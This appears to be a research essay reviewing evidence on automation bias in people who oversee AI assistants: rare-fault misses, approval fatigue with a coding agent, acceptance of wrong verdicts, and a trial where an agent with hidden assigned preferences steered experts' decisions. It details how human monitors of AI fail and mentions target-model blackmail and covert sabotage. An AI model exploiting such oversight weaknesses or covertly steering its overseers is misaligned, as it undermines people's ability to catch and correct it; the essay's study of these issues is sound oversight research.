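People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without automation. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

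One reason is that a long run of empty images teaches people to stop searching an image sooner when they have found nothing in it. People also become less willing to say that an ambiguous shape is a target. In signal detection terms, their criterion rises, even if their sensitivity stays the same.

An assistant that works well makes faults rarer in the transcripts it clears. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, one in 100 contains a fault before the assistant sorts them, but only about one in 940 of the cleared transcripts does. An overseer checking the cleared transcripts therefore has a harder search than one who has no assistant.

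Serious misconduct may be much rarer. If one transcript in 2,000 shows it, a set of 10,000 contains five cases. Suppose the assistant flags four of them, along with 200 transcripts that show no misconduct. An overseer who reads 200 of the unflagged transcripts at random has about a 2% chance of opening the fifth case. If the overseer also misses 30% of the misconduct they read, the chance of catching it falls to 1.4%.

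A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. An overseer who finds no faults in 200 transcripts can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 1.5%, and a rate of 1.5% would mean nearly 150 cases among the cleared transcripts. If the overseer misses 30% of the faults they read, the limit rises to 2.1%, or more than 200 cases.

The 30% figure is only an illustration, because reading a transcript is quite different from scanning an image. Still, rarity is a reason to think the experiments on automation understate the problem. The students in Skitka's first experiment faced an unannounced event about every 11 minutes, and half of the mammograms in the 2004 study showed cancer. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers adjust to the number of cancers they expect. An overseer who expects to find almost nothing might do considerably worse than the people in either study.

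### Losing skill and attention over time

Working with an assistant for months or years may also reduce an overseer's ability to notice problems. Lisanne Bainbridge made an early version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice, which the operator no longer gets. The remaining failures are also the unusual ones, so the operator needs more skill than before. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. People whose only task was monitoring did well in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, but that doesn't show they could keep it up for a working day. Bainbridge's essay draws on earlier research and contains no new measurements.

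Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study on loss of skill, *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of about a fifth. The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the drop. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have got used to the highlights and searched less carefully without them, which would probably be easier to reverse than lost skill.

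The researcher Stephen Casner told Inside Science that 16 pilots in a simulator study were fairly good at noticing instrument failures but poor at working out what had gone wrong. He added that pilots do not really learn how to plan such an investigation, so some of them may have lacked the skill from the start. If overseers are similar, they might notice that an assistant's report looks odd and still not know how to investigate it.

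Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, because people get less practice at looking for evidence and approve so many requests that they stop reading them. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it will produce more such plans, and overseers will have even less reason to look closely.

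This position paper has no experiment of its own, and some of its support is indirect. It cites a study of brain activity in people writing essays, and part of its evidence on agents is users' own reports. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This difference makes the overseer's job harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

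Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to the requests they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. The company had 1,053 paid testers use it in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped the command. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

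This is direct evidence about people overseeing an AI agent, though not about people auditing one. Approving a dangerous command is strictly a commission error, but the decline over a session is what fading attention would produce. Some of the decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had no real project to protect, and Anthropic was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

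Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may be saving their attention for the decisions that matter more, or the plans may need more changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval fatigue as a serious weakness of permission requests, but also cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users more often approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent. Some of these users have probably switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble, so a high approval rate alone does not prove inattention.

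## Accepting a wrong verdict from the assistant

A stated answer can change how people read the evidence, what they check and how confident they become. Suppose the assistant in the hidden-fault audit clears a transcript in which the target model does something slightly odd. An overseer who has seen no verdict might stop and reread that part, but one who has just read "no fault" may take it for a quirk, skim the rest and feel surer of the answer than the transcript justifies. Acting on a wrong answer in this way is called a commission error.

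Medicine has the best-controlled tests of whether people accept a wrong verdict, because researchers know the right answer and can make the advice wrong on purpose. These tests are indirect evidence about AI audits, but some of the tasks are quite similar to reading a transcript.

### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

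| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

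These figures compare mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones. The gap therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice, and doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without the AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The mammogram study shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does in practice. The high error rate may not exaggerate the problem, though, because someone who keeps seeing bad suggestions has more reason to become suspicious than someone who sees one a month.

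The inexperienced radiologists corrected no more of the wrong suggestions than the overseer in the 1,000-verdict audit, whose 20% correction rate may have seemed pessimistic. They also rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions. If the higher figures in the table describe the 28 correctly labelled mammograms in the second set, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the whole set right, when accepting every suggestion would have given them 70%. The very experienced ones got about 71%. Telling the inexperienced radiologists to be more sceptical might have made them reject even more of the right suggestions.

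In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a small natural widening where one artery branches from another. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of their readings without the AI, but in only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but the scans were the same in both conditions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the change.

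The false marks may have changed how the beginners interpreted a feature they had already seen, or drawn their attention to one they would have overlooked. Either could happen in an audit. For example, if the assistant highlights a polite evasion as evidence of deception, an overseer may struggle to read it as mere politeness again.

Wrong advice can also make people look less at the evidence. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, adds that readers fixated on these cancers less often and for less time. These misses are close to omission errors, but they also matter for explicit "no fault" verdicts,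 because an overseer might open every cleared transcript and still spend little time on the passage that contains the fault.

The effect on confidence is harder to see in the records. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed the BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. If overseers do the same, a confident human's agreement with the assistant may add little evidence to the assistant's verdict.

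### Flawed advice from a language model

A mark on a scan is simple advice, but language models give their conclusions in fluent prose, as when an AI assistant explains its verdict on a transcript.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested advice of this kind between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to the other half.

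Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given the unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the flawed advice and 90.5% with the unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

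These averages probably understate the effect of a bad recommendation. If they cover all six cases and the physicians did equally well on the three with sound advice, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was presumably even larger.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference could be due to help that the second group did not get. Another trial that Sánchez reviews suggests that this part was small. In that trial, 50 physicians worked through complex cases and scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different cases and physicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises more direct support from a simulated study of 223 healthcare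 professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below what they achieved without any advice from AI.

GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the cases where physicians using it scored 76%. Doctors can evidently fail to use most of a strong model's good advice, and other doctors in a similar task can be misled by bad advice. The researchers did not test why the physicians gained so little. Perhaps the physicians could not tell which advice to accept, which would explain both failures.

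The training is particularly relevant to AI evaluators, who know better than most people that language models make mistakes. Twenty hours of it was not enough to protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from automation bias. Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had it.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a breast-imaging simulation that is closer to an overseer's task, because the participants read text instead of images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional cases, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the right answers. Twenty radiology residents then read the cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. In half the readings, the estimate was off by 33 to 80 percentage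 points.

Overall, residents recommended the right next step in 84.0% of readings with a good estimate and 67.3% of those with a bad one. Nearly all of the drop came from the ten early-stage residents, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. On malignant cases, where the bad estimate made a cancer look less dangerous, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). They gave the bad estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while the early-stage residents gave them a 3.

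The study was small and included no readings without an AI estimate. It measured accuracy as agreement with two radiologists, because the patients were fictional and had no biopsy results. Even so, the set-up resembles an audit in which the overseer sees a judge model's score alongside each transcript. Among early-stage residents, bad estimates reduced accuracy more for the recommended next step (by 32 points) than for the BI-RADS category (by 19 points). An overseer might similarly describe a transcript correctly but still follow the assistant's wrong verdict on whether to escalate it.

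### Whether the "AI" label matters

None of these experiments shows that people followed the advice *because* it came from a machine. In one study that Sánchez reviews, physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, which suggests that much of what looks like automation bias is a more general tendency to follow wrong advice.

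In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a much larger test of the label, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, labeled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grader. The suggestion was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was right and the fair grade was 2. A checklist showed the teachers which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair grade.

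When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' final grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had made it, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, so Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad.

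The label also accounts for only a small part of the error. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague were still off by 1.4 points, even though the checklist nearly determined the correct grade. Anchoring on the suggested 5 probably explains much of this, although the study had no group without a suggestion to confirm it. An audit team might therefore gain little from removing every sign that a verdict came from an AI.

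Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect mainly to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. This explanation is shaky because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, and they gave these ratings after choosing their grades.

If the asymmetry carried over to audits, overseers would be especially willing to accept false alarms from an assistant. In a safety test, that would be less dangerous than accepting a false all-clear, but it would be unwise to count on the asymmetry. The early-stage residents in the breast-imaging study did badly both when the AI made a cancer look safe and when it made a benign case look dangerous.

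### Evidence that people resist the advice

Doctors in ordinary practice may be less easily swayed than participants in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the appointment, a chatbot interviewed two-thirds of the patients and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the doctors' notes on these patients from their notes on the rest. The classifier did little better than guessing, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups.

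Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. But it is a weak test of commission errors, because the researchers did not measure what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. If a doctor accepted an occasional wrong diagnosis, the notes as a whole would look much the same. The doctors also read each report for only about 15 seconds, on the patient's phone, an arrangement the researchers chose to prevent copying.

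The specialists then spoke to the patient themselves every time. This may be the most useful part of the result for audits, because it gave them their own source of evidence. An overseer who looks briefly at the verdict and then reads the full transcript is in a similar position, unlike one who reads only the assistant's summary.

Other evidence from practice is less reassuring. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. That rate is far below those in the mammography experiment, but this study involved real patients.

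The evidence of resistance is better outside medicine. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight. They attribute much of this to people's overconfidence in their own information. But participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. So a person can give an assistant's predictions too little weight on average and still fail to check its most confident mistakes.

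Some people guard against wrong verdicts by redoing the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which experts in computer science and psychology oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them started by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, which undermined the time savings. They also paid special attention to tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students whom the AI had failed by only a few points. Nobody can recheck tens of thousands of transcripts, but overseers could use similar criteria to choose which ones to read.

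### What makes a wrong verdict easier to accept

Expertise clearly protected people in the three imaging studies that compared levels of experience, though even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography study misread more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. But expertise may help only where it lets people judge the answer for themselves. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) studied people who screened creative proposals with AI recommendations. On subjective criteria, they followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when these came with written reasons, and the effect was the same for experts and non-experts. In the Greek experiment, the label had a clear effect among teachers who had postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology, but not among the others, although the differences between these groups are uncertain.

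This matters when deciding who counts as an expert in an audit. A researcher who knows how language models work may have read very few transcripts of covert sabotage, and may never have learned which of their judgments were right. Such a researcher could be more like an early-stage resident than an advanced one.

People are probably also more likely to accept a wrong verdict when it is hard to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in cancer screening because a doctor can easily inspect the region it has marked, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This is a hypothesis, but other reviews report findings that fit it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a pathology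 study in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but misled them on hard cases.

Some verdicts on transcripts are much easier to check than others. If the assistant quotes a threatening email, an overseer can check in seconds whether the target model sent it. To check a verdict that the model was "aware of being tested", the overseer may have to read the whole transcript and decide what would count as awareness. Overseers seem much more likely to accept wrong verdicts of the second kind. Easy checking doesn't guarantee that people correct errors, though. The Greek teachers had the answers marked for them and still left much of the error in place.

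The evidence on workload is thin. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) says that automation bias is more common under time pressure, but the paper is a commentary that relies on other reviews. *The Narrative AI Advantage* used mouse tracking and found that when the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who engaged more deeply with the recommendation overrode it more often. Careful reading may have caused the overrides, or screeners who already disagreed may have spent longer looking for reasons.

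Extra time doesn't solve the problem by itself. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still lost accuracy. An overseer who spends five minutes on each of the 585 flagged transcripts in the earlier example needs almost 49 hours, and so is likely to feel more pressure than the physicians did to accept a plausible verdict.

People might also judge an assistant by its first few answers. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions but had no group that began with wrong ones, so their study can't show whether the good start mattered. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites an experiment that varied the order of right and wrong diagnostic suggestions and found that it made no difference to whether physicians accepted later ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*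 describes a study in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

The evidence that first impressions cause commission errors is therefore weaker than the evidence for expertise or difficulty of checking. An audit team should not expect a few early mistakes, or a warning at the top of the report, to keep overseers alert. A longer record may have more influence, as it did in the monitoring experiments, but it can mislead if it was built on easy verdicts. For example, being right about a hundred obvious threats is little evidence that an assistant can recognise subtle sabotage.

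## When the assistant proposes the hypotheses

An overseer can check a verdict against a transcript, but the hypotheses determine which transcripts the audit produces. In the hidden-fault audit, an overseer who checks every verdict perfectly can still miss a fault that none of the assistant's five hypotheses covers.

A first suggestion can pull the overseer's estimate towards it (anchoring). It can also lead the overseer to think of fewer rival explanations, or to stop looking once a suggestion seems to fit, which doctors call premature closure. Suppose the overseer knows that the target model has some fault, and gives each of the assistant's five hypotheses a 14% chance of being right, leaving 30% for faults that nobody has proposed. Tests then rule out four of the hypotheses and produce a result that would occur 60% of the time if the fifth were right and 30% of the time if the fault were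 an unproposed one. An overseer who considers only the list would accept the fifth hypothesis, although it now has a 48% chance of being right and an unproposed fault has a 52% chance.

None of the experiments below involved people auditing an AI model. One comes fairly close because it tested professionals using an AI agent to answer questions with no single right answer.

### How a first value or a list shapes judgment

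In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974). They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an exact estimate. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65.

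Professionals anchor too. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced their choice. In another experiment, researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

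An asking price usually carries some information about what a house is worth, so the estate agents had better reason to use it than the lawyers had to use the dice. The agents' denial that it influenced them should worry an audit team more, because if overseers are like them, asking overseers whether the assistant influenced them will reveal little.

Requarth also argues that noticing a wrong suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's sense of the problem has shifted. For example, an overseer might reject the assistant's hypothesis that the target model flatters users, but still spend the rest of the day thinking about how the model treats users rather than how it handles files. Requarth's evidence for such unnoticed shifts is suggestive. In one experiment, people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards the views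 the suggestions favoured. Most did not notice, and warning them beforehand made no difference. But these people were expressing opinions, whereas an overseer has evidence that can contradict the assistant's suggestions.

People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people raised the probability they gave to "all other problems" by far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. An assistant's list of hypotheses is much like a diagram with missing branches, except that nobody knows which ones are missing.

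### The Anthropic trial of judgment calls

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, but the experts still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something has had.

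Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members a subsidised advisory service, and about 40% of them had enrolled. Its board would roll the service out to every farm only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and would otherwise discontinue it. The board had not defined productivity. Participants worked with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

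To reach the estimate, participants had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat this preference as its own view, raise it when the decision came up, and make the strongest honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly contradicted that view. Participants did not know about any of this.

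*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and a Chinese press account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each decision.

| Decision | Options | Chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
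| How to compare farms | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

Overall, participants chose the assistant's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The flip rate, which measures how far people's choices shift with the assistant's randomly assigned preference, was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody deliberately went against the assistant, the random assignment determined about 72% of the decisions, and participants would have made the same choice either way in the other 28%.

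The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but it had less direct influence there. 新智元 reports that 54% of participants recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one, and 36% when it opposed one. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Participants seemed more willing to make a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but that 23-point effect could also easily be due to chance.

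The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the four earlier choices. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%, so once participants had an estimate, they had little left to decide. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Some of that improvement may come from fitting a formula to a small sample, but this indirect influence is a plausible explanation.

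AI audits involve decisions of this kind. In Thomson's blackmail example, the definition of blackmail determined whether a change to the prompt looked like a large safety improvement. If an assistant had favoured one definition at the start and the overseer had accepted it, that choice would have determined the conclusion without anyone having to argue about it.

### Switching sides and explaining it afterwards

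KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German press account, reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Analysts who had already stated a preference often abandoned it when the agent disagreed. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Of these analysts, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, compared with only 6% when it agreed, so ordinary second thoughts explain very little of the switching. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before asking Claude Code to carry it out. The agent wrote the code, then argued for the other option on two decisions, and the analyst accepted its choices in one short line.

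After the task, participants explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to see their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

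The evidence of denial is weaker here than it was for the estate agents. The questionnaire asked for reasons, so an analyst who found the AI agent's argument convincing could sincerely repeat it without thinking to mention the source. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, someone who read only the written justifications would not have known how much the AI agent had contributed.

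Participants' confidence would not have revealed who had followed the agent either. Those who followed it on all four decisions rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for those who went against it at least once. Nobody suspected that the agent's views had been assigned.

No single choice in the trial was clearly a mistake, because both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong opinion about how to weight farms loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion. But the board was paying for an expert's judgment, and in many cases it got the result of several arbitrary choices. KIberblick adds that a reviewer who looked only for errors would not have noticed this, because no individual decision was wrong.

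### How far the trial applies to ordinary work

Unlike a normal assistant, the agent had instructions to take a side. According to KIberblick, it rarely explained why a competent expert might prefer the other option. An assistant that explained both sides might have much less influence. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not the field. Almost a third had at most two years of professional experience. Someone who has studied deception in language models for years might hold firmer views about how to measure it.

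IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese press account, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference between groups.

Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration lets researchers adjust a plan to fit what they have already seen, which is a reason for caution about the smaller effects. But it can hardly explain a 72-point difference between randomly assigned options.

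When the researchers ran the task without assigning the agent any preferences, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. These choices were presumably better than random ones and may have reflected good statistical practice, so following them could improve an analysis. But if many analysts follow the same agent, their agreement will look like independent confirmation even though it comes partly from using the same model.

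Giving the agent a different belief may not restore the variety. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares AI agents with human research teams on the question of whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Prior beliefs about immigration were a major reason the human teams' estimates differed. Adding an anti-immigration belief to two AI agents' prompts hardly changed their estimates, which moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. This is reassuring for anyone worried that an assistant will tell overseers what they want to hear, but it also suggests that two overseers with opposite expectations could get nearly the same analysis.

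The trial does not support keeping the assistant out of the work. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know which analyses were assisted found serious flaws in six of the 11 unassisted analyses (55%), compared with three of the 50 assisted ones (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. The difference in flaws is unlikely to be due to chance, but because the 11 chose to work without AI, they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Even so, an audit team that banned assistants to protect its overseers' independence might get more seriously flawed analyses.

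Other evidence suggests that how much people delegate matters. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. The study was small, and people may have delegated more because they were struggling.

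Expertise seems to have helped in the study by Ma and colleagues but not in the Anthropic trial, perhaps because the tasks differed. An expert can recognise an invalid solution, but when both options are valid, expertise does not clearly favour either one, and a fluent argument may be enough to determine the choice. Many choices at the hypothesis stage of an audit are between valid options.

### Suggestions while a doctor is still thinking

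The analysts in the Anthropic trial chose between two options the researchers had prepared. Doctors with a puzzling patient have to think of the options themselves, which is closer to what an overseer does at the start of an audit.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI assistant in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors in Spain and patients simulated by GPT-4o. In a randomly chosen portion of the consultations, the assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to carry out. In the rest, the doctors worked without it. The doctors submitted up to three diagnoses at the end of each consultation.

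After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctors' *first* diagnosis was correct in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

So suggestions do not always narrow an inquiry. This assistant seems to have helped doctors keep considering the right explanation, perhaps because it listed several possibilities, whereas the agent in the Anthropic trial argued for one. Its suggested questions may also have helped doctors get useful information. The study did not test these features separately, so we can't tell from it which mattered.

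Cusacovich and colleagues also looked at cases where the assistant rated a wrong diagnosis as highly likely. They had run the assistant in the background during the unassisted consultations, so they knew what it would have suggested. Doctors who could see the wrong suggestion submitted a matching first diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so it is only weak evidence of over-reliance.

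The background suggestions make this a much better test than a simple count of agreements. Doctors would often have made the assistant's mistakes alone, so a simple count could have led a reader to conclude that they adopted those mistakes from the assistant more than half of the time. The cases were deliberately difficult, and doctors and AI were presumably prone to some of the same wrong diagnoses.

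The overlap may have another cause. The assistant had access only to the conversation, not the case notes. If a doctor settled on the wrong disease early and asked only about its symptoms, the assistant would have received one-sided evidence. It might then have repeated the doctor's mistake, which the doctor could have taken for a second opinion. Something similar could happen in an audit if an overseer mentions a suspicion at the start and the assistant bases its hypotheses on it.

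The comparison favoured the assistant in one respect, because doctors in the unassisted consultations could not look anything up. The researchers' affiliations also include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The most useful comparison for an audit team would be between an assistant that makes suggestions from the start and one that waits until the doctor has formed a list, but the study does not report this.

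### Choosing what to investigate in AI safety research

Unlike doctors, who eventually get a test result, people in AI safety research often have to decide which ideas deserve months of work before anybody can know whether the ideas are good. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that if experts defer to AI on these decisions, AI preferences will shape the research meant to keep AI safe.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI models make these choices, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experts had labelled the better one. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best model's score was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

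Newer models have not done better. In a November rerun reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026), two scored close to chance and one scored below it. The low scores may be partly bad luck, but they may also mean that the models prefer qualities in a proposal that experts consider unimportant. Either way, a model's skill at tasks with checkable answers seems to be a poor guide to its taste in research ideas.

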